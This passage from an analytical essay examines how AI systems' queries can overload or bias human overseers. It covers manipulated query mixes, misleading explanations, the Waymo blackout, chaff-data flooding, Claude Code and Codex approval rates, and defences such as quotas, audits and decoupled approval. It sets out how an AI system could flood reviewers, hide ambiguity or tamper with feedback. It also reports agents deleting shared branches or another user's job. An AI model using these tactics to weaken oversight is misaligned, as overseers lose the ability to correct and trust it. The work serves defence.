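| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | More called threats |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals fell from 33% to 4% | More rejected |

The participant numbers include comparison groups for whom the mix stayed the same. The third study offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent participants. By the study's statistical measure, the shift was smaller in the group that could win the bonus, but it didn't disappear.

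The seventh study comes closest to an overseer's work. Participants played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

An attacker could use this in either direction. A seller whose slang advertisement is borderline could post many blatant violations from throwaway accounts, so that the advertisement looks mild to moderators by comparison. The fifth study suggests that this could work. Someone who wanted the platform to remove patients' questions could send harmless posts until a question about side effects became one of the more suspicious things in the queue.

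A system with a stake in the answer could do the same by choosing which queries to ask. Even if every query were truthful and every case real, the overseer's idea of a violation would still shift, and the learner would mistake the shifted boundary for the intended rule. When a case was settled before the mix of queries changed, this is a form of false ambiguity. It would be difficult to detect because an auditor would find nothing wrong with any single query.

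The effect may depend on how extreme the clear cases are, as well as how often they appear. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report a later finding by Levari that the shift shrinks or disappears if the rare category also comes to include more extreme items, which keeps borderline items in the same relative position. People seem to judge each item partly by where it falls in the range they have seen. Moderators who still see an occasional extreme violation might therefore judge borderline cases more consistently than those who see only mild violations.

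Albrecht and Spektor also trained a tiny neural network on a similar changing mix, and it erred in the opposite direction from people. In a test where one category was rare, it recognized 61 percent of the rare items and nearly all of the common ones. The result may not carry over to much larger models, but developers who use simulated overseers to test a system that asks questions can't assume that the simulation will err in the same direction as a person.

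Attempts to repeat the effect have had mixed results. Devine and colleagues reported in 2022 that young women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call ambiguous ones overweight. Clearer Thinking's replication project repeated the experiment in 2024 with 201 women, compared with 419 in the original, and found no significant effect. The replicators blame the design, which showed so few bodies in the range where people are unsure that the sample was too small. That may not fully explain the result, because the original experiment used the same design and estimated the effect at 3.85. The replication estimated it at 0.53, with a 95 percent interval from −0.38 to 1.43, well below the original figure.

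### How feedback changes the direction

Lyu and colleagues studied why rarity makes people stricter about what counts as a target in some experiments and looser in others. They recruited 60 people online to judge blue and purple dots and analysed the results of 51. Each person did 600 trials with feedback after every answer and 600 without any. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 percent after 200 trials.

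After the drop, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. Sensitivity stayed largely the same in both conditions, so the change in the mix had moved the threshold for calling a dot blue in opposite directions.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people notice how often they say "yes" and may start saying it more if it becomes unusually rare. They suggest that people who are told about their errors also notice that most of these are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less. The researchers repeated the experiment with 48 people and a range of rounded and bumpy shapes. People who did the trials with feedback first kept their strict threshold in the later trials without feedback and showed no widening there.

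An overseer answering an AI system's queries often gets no prompt feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells in which rarity raised people's threshold for reporting a target when they got feedback. Without feedback, the threshold didn't reliably move in either direction, and in the blood-cell task this was true of experts as well as novices. This suggests that rare violations would do less than one might expect to make moderators without feedback too quick to remove posts. Across the collection of experiments, feedback after every trial made the rise in threshold larger by about 0.97 standard deviations, though the estimate is imprecise (0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect for jobs where people rarely learn how they did.

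So a flood of harmless queries should do the most harm to overseers who get quick feedback. Withholding feedback isn't an obvious solution, because overseers also need it to learn the rules.

Anyone who controls the feedback can shift the threshold more directly. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people call too many images cancerous, reversing the usual effect. In an earlier experiment, Schwark and colleagues made people more willing to say "yes" by telling them that some of their correct "no" answers were misses.

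Both teams lied to participants to improve detection, but an attacker could use selective feedback to reduce it. A seller could appeal every removal, while nobody reports the advertisements that moderators wrongly allowed. Moderators would then hear a lot about wrongful removals and almost nothing about misses. If Lyu and colleagues are right, this should raise the moderators' threshold for removing an advertisement, even if every successful appeal is deserved. Their error record would also exaggerate how often they remove advertisements wrongly and hide many of their misses.

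### Explanations written to mislead

In most of these experiments, nobody was trying to make participants accept a wrong answer, and no AI system was asking them questions. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested an attacker who can't change an AI system's answer but can change how the system explains it. This resembles a query that comes with a recommendation.

The 205 participants came from a US university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each saw 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations, following instructions about the type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout to use. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason.

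In about 65 percent of ratings, participants said the explanation was the main reason for their rating. Among these, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. But people who recognized a wrong answer would often have cited their own knowledge instead, which excludes them from this comparison. Participants who relied on their own knowledge rated wrong answers 4.47 and right ones 5.76 on average. Across all ratings, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher, so participants could distinguish them from wrong answers to some extent.

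How well they did so depended on the subject.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In the first two subjects, participants trusted the wrong answers more. Fan and colleagues suggest that explanations in those subjects can sound factual and authoritative, while in the others people can check the reasoning or draw on what they know.

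The most trusted wrong explanations read like the work of an expert. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. The most successful combination was step-by-step reasoning with citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. With it, people trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones. That figure may be partly due to luck, because the experiment had 126 possible combinations, with an average of only about 49 ratings of wrong answers for each, and a few of them would score highly by chance.

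Participants with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers nearly 0.6 points less than right ones, compared with 0.19 points less for those with less formal education. The gap was 0.14 points for people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 for those over 65, although few participants were that old. Fan and colleagues also class people with strong initial trust in AI as especially vulnerable. These participants gave wrong answers the highest average rating of any trust group, 4.61, but they rated right answers 5.78, so they also distinguished the two better than the other groups did. In signal detection terms, their problem looks more like a low threshold for trusting than poor sensitivity.

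Trust also fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, which took 45 minutes on average. This could be due to suspicion or fatigue, and the experiment can't separate them because every participant saw mostly wrong answers. After a participant had rated one wrong answer 3 or lower, the next rating averaged 4.1. After ten such ratings in a row, it was close to 2. Fan and colleagues conclude that repeated detection erodes trust. Some of the drop probably occurs because only people who give low ratings anyway are likely to give ten in a row. If the erosion is real, an attacker could send obviously bad explanations until the overseer stops believing the honest ones.

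Attackers would mainly use such explanations to make clear cases look ambiguous, for example with a calm, well-referenced argument that a seller's advertisement is educational. The experiment doesn't show how much such an argument would add, because both the right and the wrong answers came with explanations. It also measured trust ratings, while an overseer has to make a decision and may be accountable for it. Fan and colleagues note that doctors, lawyers and other professionals might respond differently from their lay participants.

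Question difficulty matters most for a system that asks only about unclear cases, because it decides the easy cases alone and leaves its overseer with mostly hard ones. In this experiment, participants rated their trust in wrong answers to easy questions at 3.69 and in right answers at 4.98. They were least able to spot a wrong answer on hard questions, where they trusted wrong answers 0.20 points more than right ones.

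## What deployed systems show about overload

A company running a real system has less control than researchers running an experiment over how many questions people have to answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis sent remote staff requests to confirm that they could cross, the staff fell behind, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. The outage was an accident, but an attacker would want much the same result.

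### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. A car may still request a "confirmation check" before it crosses, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the week of the outage. The request goes to human "fleet response" agents (Insurance Journal, 2025). Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

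In January, Waymo (2026) gave its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, a timeline. The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars crossed those intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car after the rest. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total doesn't show how many cars were waiting for an answer.

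The filing gives no response times. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first withheld even the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had per remote operator, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. It did disclose that it has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported. If all 70 had been on duty and had served only the cars in the blackout area, each would have had about 12 cars.

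The overload also affected people who had nothing to do with the cars' questions. City emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage.

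Ambiguity only partly explains why the cars requested human checks. Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they requested confirmation that it was safe and appropriate to apply the rule at a particular junction. Waymo describes these checks as occasional, while Axios says the cars are programmed to request them at dark lights. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but without the number of requests, nobody outside the company can tell how often they requested a check.

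Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. Each car stopped and sent a request, as its designers intended, but the company didn't have enough people to answer all the requests at once.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. At the March hearing, the company described a system for deciding which operational problems to handle first, but declined to say when it would expand its capacity to respond.

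If the cars become too decisive, they could send fewer requests but leave more unclear cases unreported. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car would have been wrong to treat the dark signal there as an ordinary four-way stop. A car in a marked region still has to recognize those junctions.

### Why a shared cause is worse

Suppose a company's remote staff can answer 600 queries an hour from its cars and normally receive 400. If the queries arise independently, the hourly number typically varies by about 20 (the square root of 400), so it would almost never exceed 600. But a power cut affects many cars at once and could raise the number to 1,200 for an hour.

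| Hour | New queries | Answered | Backlog at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| 3 | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 600 | 0 |

The surge lasts one hour, but the backlog takes three more hours to clear because the staff can spare only 200 answers an hour. If the same 2,400 queries had arrived evenly over the four hours, there would have been no backlog.

If the staff answer in order of arrival, a query that arrives at the end of the first hour waits a full hour, even if it has nothing to do with the power cut. The average wait over the four hours is 30 minutes. Adding enough staff to raise capacity by a third, to 800 queries an hour, would cut the recovery time by two thirds, because the backlog would peak at 400 and then clear in one hour.

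The example assumes that a waiting car causes no further queries. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. He points out that staff may need to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate problem. If each waiting car led to one more query every three hours, a backlog of 600 would produce 200 new queries an hour. That would use up all the spare capacity, and the backlog would stop shrinking.

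One advantage of a shared cause is that a single answer may settle many queries. Suppose someone notices the surge after 15 minutes and marks the region as blacked out, and the number of new queries immediately returns to normal. By then 300 queries have arrived and the staff have answered 150. The remaining 150 take 45 minutes to clear. Waymo's new alert and region marker could work this way if staff act on them quickly. On the day of the outage, requests surged about five hours after the first signals went dark, and Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge.

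An attacker could also exploit a shared cause, since confusing a thousand cars with one disruption would take far less effort than tricking each car separately.

### Chaff data

MITRE, an American non-profit, already lists deliberate overload in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes an adversary who sends data that makes a system report more detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them. Chaff refers to the metal strips that military aircraft drop to fill an enemy's radar screen with false echoes.

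The entry now also covers AI agents. An adversary may spam them with low-severity events, or with actions that require human approval, to use up the reviewers' time. An older copy of the entry held by CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, covers only detections, so MITRE evidently added agents later.

Neither version depends on ambiguity. Chaff that resembles an intrusion may cause a confident false alarm, and an action may need approval because a fixed rule requires it, however clear the case is. A system that recognized ambiguous cases perfectly could still send its overseer too many requests. The entry doesn't name an incident, so it shows that specialists consider the attack plausible, but it doesn't show how often the attack happens.

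### The curl project's bug bounty

People using AI overwhelmed the open-source project curl with reports. Curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders over $100,000 for reporting 87 confirmed security vulnerabilities.

In *The pressure*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, recalls how his complaints about useless AI-written reports led up to the closure of the project's bug bounty. In earlier years, more than 15 percent of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5 percent did. If a report takes two hours to check, the team's time per real vulnerability would have risen from at most about 13 hours to at least 40.

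Stenberg tried several remedies, which he described in a talk covered by the Linux and free software news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project explained that the money encouraged people to "make up" problems in bad faith.

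The flood probably wasn't an attempt to exhaust the team. Each reporter could hope for a reward from a report that took little effort to produce, while the team had to spend time reading it. The false reports resembled false ambiguity because they presented harmless code as something the team had to investigate, but no AI system was asking curl's developers about an unclear case.

Money can't fully explain the rise in reports to curl. Stenberg suspects it was a large part of the cause, but he also reports that other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise. Reports fell substantially after curl stopped paying, but curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so it's unclear which change caused the drop.

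Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty, and soon faced a different kind of overload. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that almost every report now involves AI, but most are very good. In an informal poll, developers from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. Curl was getting more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

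These reports are harder to deal with than the junk in one respect, because the team can't ignore them. For each real flaw, someone has to verify the claim, write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared and publish an advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work and worried about his colleagues' health. Removing an incentive to send false reports may reduce flooding, but a team also needs enough people to handle the true ones.

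### How often users approve a coding agent's requests

A coding agent may interrupt its user because a fixed rule requires permission for a command, even when the user's instructions are clear, or because it can't determine what the user wants. The approval rates that developers published in 2026 mostly concern permission rules, so they provide little evidence of how people answer questions about ambiguous cases.

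Claude Code's standard settings required approval for every file change and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, worked inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asked before doing anything outside it. The figures for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Those for Codex come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

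| Request | Trigger | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt in Claude Code | Fixed rule | User | 93% or 97% approved, depending on the report |
| Proposed plan in Claude Code | Agent presents a plan for approval | User | 39% rejected |
| Codex action outside the sandbox | Fixed boundary | A second AI agent | 99.1% approved |

Anthropic takes the 97 percent figure as a sign that many users click through without reading. The figure alone can't show this, just as a high override rate for hospital alerts doesn't prove that staff ignore them by habit. The rejection rate for plans is more informative because it shows that users of the same product do reject requests that give them something substantial to judge.

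Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that the check had allowed.

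The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. On these figures, an attacker who delayed a dangerous command until the user had answered 50 harmless prompts would cut the chance of a refusal by about two thirds. But the testers failed to refuse about 83 percent of dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue can explain only a small part of these failures.

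A company ran this study on a feature it was about to make standard, and the conditions may have encouraged carelessness, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. The testers may also have differed in ways that affected both how many prompts they saw and how carefully they read them. The published figures don't include how often testers refused harmless commands. Without that rate, the measures used in laboratory studies of tired or biased reviewers can't show whether the testers became worse at recognizing danger or just less willing to refuse.

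OpenAI's figures show that permission prompts rarely need a refusal. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 went outside the sandbox and would have interrupted the user under manual approval. A second AI agent approved 713 and denied 7. Reviewing all 720 at 30 seconds each would have taken a person six hours.

### What users and developers changed

Many users turned the interruptions off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Asking for approval too often can therefore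 leave people with less oversight than asking only about important actions.

Both companies moved most of the decisions from the user to a second AI model. With OpenAI's version, Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often. Anthropic announced its version, auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August. In October it announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

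Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

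Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from ambiguity about consent. The check identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might overwrite the shared history of those changes. The instruction doesn't mention overwriting history, but it could be read as permission to do so. Replacing the user with a second model avoids the problem of fatigue, but someone or something still has to decide what the user meant.

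### How often agents stop to ask

Far less information is available about questions that arise from ambiguity. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, a turn being the agent's work between one user message and the next. The agent stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21 percent), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent), ask for missing passwords or access (12 percent), and get approval before acting (11 percent).

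Only the 13 percent clearly concern ambiguous cases, though some choices between approaches probably do too. For example, an overseer who wanted fewer interruptions could provide the missing passwords in advance and still receive every question about what the instructions meant.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is consistent with the agent having some sense of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic warns that it may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

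Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, which would be a reasonable use of limited attention but only works for mistakes they can notice and stop in time.

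### Ambiguity that agents settled alone

Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes vague requests that Claude Code should have asked about. One user told the agent to "cancel my job". It searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked it to "clean up old branches" of a code repository. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

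Both are hidden ambiguity, but Anthropic attributes its incidents to overeagerness and honest mistakes, and reports that it doesn't currently see models pursuing goals of their own. None of the deployed systems described here gives evidence of an AI system hiding or inventing ambiguity on purpose. Claude Mythos Preview's widened confidence interval comes closer, but it didn't involve asking anyone a question.

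Counts of queries and approvals would be a poor way to detect such behaviour, because they leave out the questions an agent never asked. Anthropic's automated check instead compares each command with what the user asked for. The check uses the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't influence the result by claiming that the user had already agreed.

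## Rules for asking and answering that limit the damage

Besides restricting what an automated check can read, developers can limit an attack with rules about who asks, who answers and what happens when no one answers. These rules don't require changes to the model, unlike SARD, which retrains the component that assigns cases. But each rule has a drawback, such as taking more of the overseer's time or reducing users' privacy. Researchers have tested only a few of these rules against an adversary, mostly in simulations, so the argument for the rest relies on arithmetic.

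### Capping the overseer's work

Suppose an overseer can answer 100 queries a day with care, and 1,000 arrive, 900 of them from an attacker. Answering them all would leave a tenth of the normal time for each. With a cap of 100, the overseer keeps to the normal pace but leaves 900 queries unanswered. If the overseer works in order of arrival, an attacker who sends all 900 first fills the cap. An overseer who picks 100 queries at random will answer about 10 of the 100 genuine ones and about 90 of the attacker's.

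*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes a cap on reviewers' time for institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit work. The institution would compare past workloads with error rates and set the cap below the point where errors start to rise. An attacker who sends unusually long submissions could then reduce the number that reviewers finish, but couldn't make them hurry. Hurried reviewers tend to become lenient. Naito cites a study of patent examiners who got less time for each application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

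*Queue & AI* (2026) predicts a similar effect in a mathematical model of people who review AI drafts. In a crowded queue, every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the reviewer does best by passing more medium-risk drafts unchecked. Without a cap, an overloaded overseer may approve the overflow without reading it.

Naito proves that a cap on review time holds whatever queries arrive, but that the backlog grows without limit if the average load admitted for review exceeds the cap. If unanswered queries stay in the queue, ten days of the flood in the example would leave 9,000 of them, or 90 days' work.

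### Choosing what happens without an answer

In the example, the overseer decides 100 cases a day and the default applies to the other 900. If the default lets unanswered cases proceed, flooding gives a seller's advertisement a 90 percent chance of appearing without review. If it blocks them, flooding prevents about 90 of the 100 genuine users from posting that day, which may be what a competitor or a political opponent wants. Lorenz and colleagues describe the same choice for systems that abstain, where using the fallback when resources are limited reduces either integrity or availability.

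The better default while a question is unanswered depends on which mistake does more harm. Holding back a post for a day is usually less harmful than publishing an advertisement for illegal medicines, but a self-driving car that stops at a junction can block an ambulance. A coding agent could continue with edits that it can undo and wait for an answer before it deletes anything. Its developers would need to list the reversible actions in advance, because an agent that decided for itself which actions were reversible could get around the rule by misclassifying them.

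An attacker may also be able to change the default if it depends on the average case in the queue. Suppose that wrongly publishing an advertisement does 20 times as much harm as holding back an innocent post. Holding every unanswered post is then better if more than 1 in 21, or about 5 percent, are advertisements. If 10 of 100 unanswered posts are advertisements, the platform should hold them all. After an attacker adds 900 harmless posts, the share falls to 1 percent and publishing everything seems better. It isn't, because holding the attacker's own posts harms nobody, but the platform can't tell which posts those are. The platform can avoid this mistake by fixing the default before a flood begins.

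### Quotas and false identities

A quota limits how many queries each source can cause. Suppose the 100 genuine queries come from 100 different users and the quota is one query per account per day. The overseer still answers 100 queries, drawn at random from those within the quota.

| Attacker's accounts | Queries within the quota | Genuine queries answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 99 |
| 10 | 110 | 91 |
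| 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 10 |

A per-account quota prevents almost all the damage an attacker could do with one account, but it doesn't reduce the damage from an attacker with 900 accounts.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, simulated a quota in a dataspace, a system through which companies share data under contracts. AI agents draft changes to the sharing rules, and people must approve them. When one company flooded the approval queue, the reviewers handled 3,340 drafts from the other companies and 3,860 from the flooder. With a quota for each company, they handled 7,116 and 84. The total was 7,200 both times, so the quota only redistributed the reviewers' time, and the number of companies they could serve stayed the same. The simulation had a single flooder, and a company in a dataspace can't easily pose as many companies, whereas an attacker on a public platform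 can more easily pose as many users.

A strict quota also penalizes users with several genuine questions. If 20 users had five each, a quota of one would exclude 80 of their 100 queries and leave the overseer idle for most of the day. The overseer could instead take one query from each source in turn and repeat while time remained. Against an attacker with one account, this would answer about 95 of the 100 genuine queries, but it would still fail against an attacker with hundreds of accounts.

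Quotas depend on checking identities. Naito reports that the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month in 2026, and argues that such limits fail if people can invent or borrow accounts. Charging a fee for extra submissions would deter some attackers, but a fee high enough to deter a rich one would exclude many other people. Naito instead proposes making a verified person wait for each extra submission. An attacker could hire people to wait, but would need to hire more of them to send more submissions. This approach reduces privacy and causes delays. A patient who wants to ask about a drug's side effects, for example, may not want to prove who they are first.

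Quotas on the number of queries also don't limit how much work each one takes. Naito suggests a score based on features a computer can count, such as length and number of references. The score divides each feature by its usual value and multiplies together the ratios above 1. In the simplest version, a submission twice as long as usual with five times as many references scores 10. Nobody has tested whether this score predicts review time, and language models make it easy to rewrite a submission to fit any published formula.

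Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling capacity, with no further hiring, delays overload by 2.6 years when the load grows by 30 percent a year.

### Asking fewer questions

The system can also protect the query budget by asking less often. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but each further review lowers its reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 percent. An attacker hides one malicious action behind a series of harmless ones.

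Sending fewer routine actions to the reviewer made flooding harder but didn't prevent it. When the guard sent 88 percent of them, the attack had a 40 percent chance of success with 50 harmless actions. When it sent only 26 percent, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions, and its chance of success reached its maximum of about 80 percent by 250.

To ask less, the guard has to allow riskier actions on its own. The simulation assumes that the malicious action reaches the reviewer, but an attacker might design one that the more permissive guard allows without asking. Turan also assumed how quickly the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people.

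Grouping similar cases reduces the number of queries without weakening the safeguard. The overseer can handle a flood of 900 similar posts about side effects by answering one query, if the filter applies that answer to all of them. But an attacker may hide an advertisement in the group. If the overseer checks five of the 900 posts at random, the chance of seeing a single planted advertisement is about 0.6 percent.

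The filter can group cases more safely by their verdicts under each of its plausible hypotheses. The slang advertisement and the patients' questions get opposite verdicts under each of the filter's two readings, so the filter would never group them together, however similar their wording. This protection depends on the filter scoring the post correctly under each hypothesis, and an attacker can still get an advertisement into the wrong group by padding it until its scores match those of innocent posts.

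### Randomly checking cases the system didn't ask about

To find hidden ambiguity, somebody has to check cases that the system decided alone. Suppose it should have asked about a share r of those cases. The probability that n random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 1 percent and n = 300, this is about 95 percent. The checker also has to recognize the ambiguity. If they recognize only half of such cases, the effective r is half as large.

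| Share wrongly withheld | Checker recognizes | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | All | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | Half | 14% | 5,990 |

An overseer who can give 100 answers a day would need three full days for 300 checks and could answer no queries during that time. Setting aside ten answers a day for checks would avoid this but spread the checks over a month. The owner could estimate how many ambiguities the checkers recognize by planting cases known to be ambiguous among the ones they check. Naito recommends similar tests with planted errors to detect when reviewers' work gets worse.

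A clean result may not apply to unusual cases. Lee and Lee tested a filter that removes protected data before an AI model receives it. They found no leaks in 105 cases and infer that the leak rate for cases of that kind is below roughly 3.5 percent. They also tried 16 harder cases, in which the protected value was, for example, part of a free-text description or a scanned attachment. The filter leaked the value in all seven that their automated checker could assess. The results for the other nine are unknown.

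Random checks are also weak when the fault affects only a small group. Suppose slang advertisements are 0.5 percent of all posts and the filter wrongly decides a fifth of them without asking. These cases are then 0.1 percent of all posts, so 300 random checks have only a 26 percent chance of finding one. If the auditors divided the posts into 20 kinds and checked 15 of each, the chance would rise to 96 percent, but only if slang advertisements were one of the kinds. The auditors would have to guess in advance where the fault might be, as auditors who test calibration must.

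Audits are more likely to catch a system that hides many ambiguities than one that hides a single ambiguity. If auditors check 300 of 10,000 cases a day, they have at most a 3 percent chance of discovering any one hidden ambiguity, which is below the 5 percent needed to deter the coding assistant in the earlier example. A system that hid ten ambiguities would face a 26 percent chance that the auditors checked at least one. The deterrent is therefore much stronger if a single discovery leads the owner to suspend the system. The auditors must also draw the sample themselves from a complete log, because a system or owner who chose the sample could leave out incriminating cases.

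### Separating the question from the stake

A system is less able to steer a human's answer if something else chooses the question. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents an early version of this idea for training. At each step, the agent picks one action to take and independently picks another to ask about. The supervisor says how good the second action would be, and the agent learns only from that answer.

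Suppose an agent can work honestly, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper with the feedback, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 points to the next rating. In ordinary training, where the agent is rated on the action it takes, it gets 10 for tampering and 1 for honest work, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent chooses which action to ask about independently of which action to take, and picks each option half the time. Tampering then adds 10 points to half the ratings for each action. Honest work averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to work honestly.

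Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples and the feedback depends on the positions of blocks they can push. An ordinary agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes. An agent that learned from approval of the actions it took tampered in 18 percent, and the decoupled version of the same agent in 6 percent. An agent trained on feedback it couldn't alter also tampered in 6 percent, so the remaining tampering was probably accidental. Penalizing the ordinary agent whenever a detector noticed tampering didn't help, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and still tampered in 84 percent of episodes. A trained network supplied the approval in these experiments, so they don't show how people would respond.

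The method assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, because some actions raise approval specifically for themselves. For example, a coding assistant might leave a note arguing for rewriting the tests. The note would make the user more likely to approve rewriting them but not anything else, so decoupling wouldn't remove the incentive to tamper. The supervisor must also judge actions that the agent never takes, which is harder.

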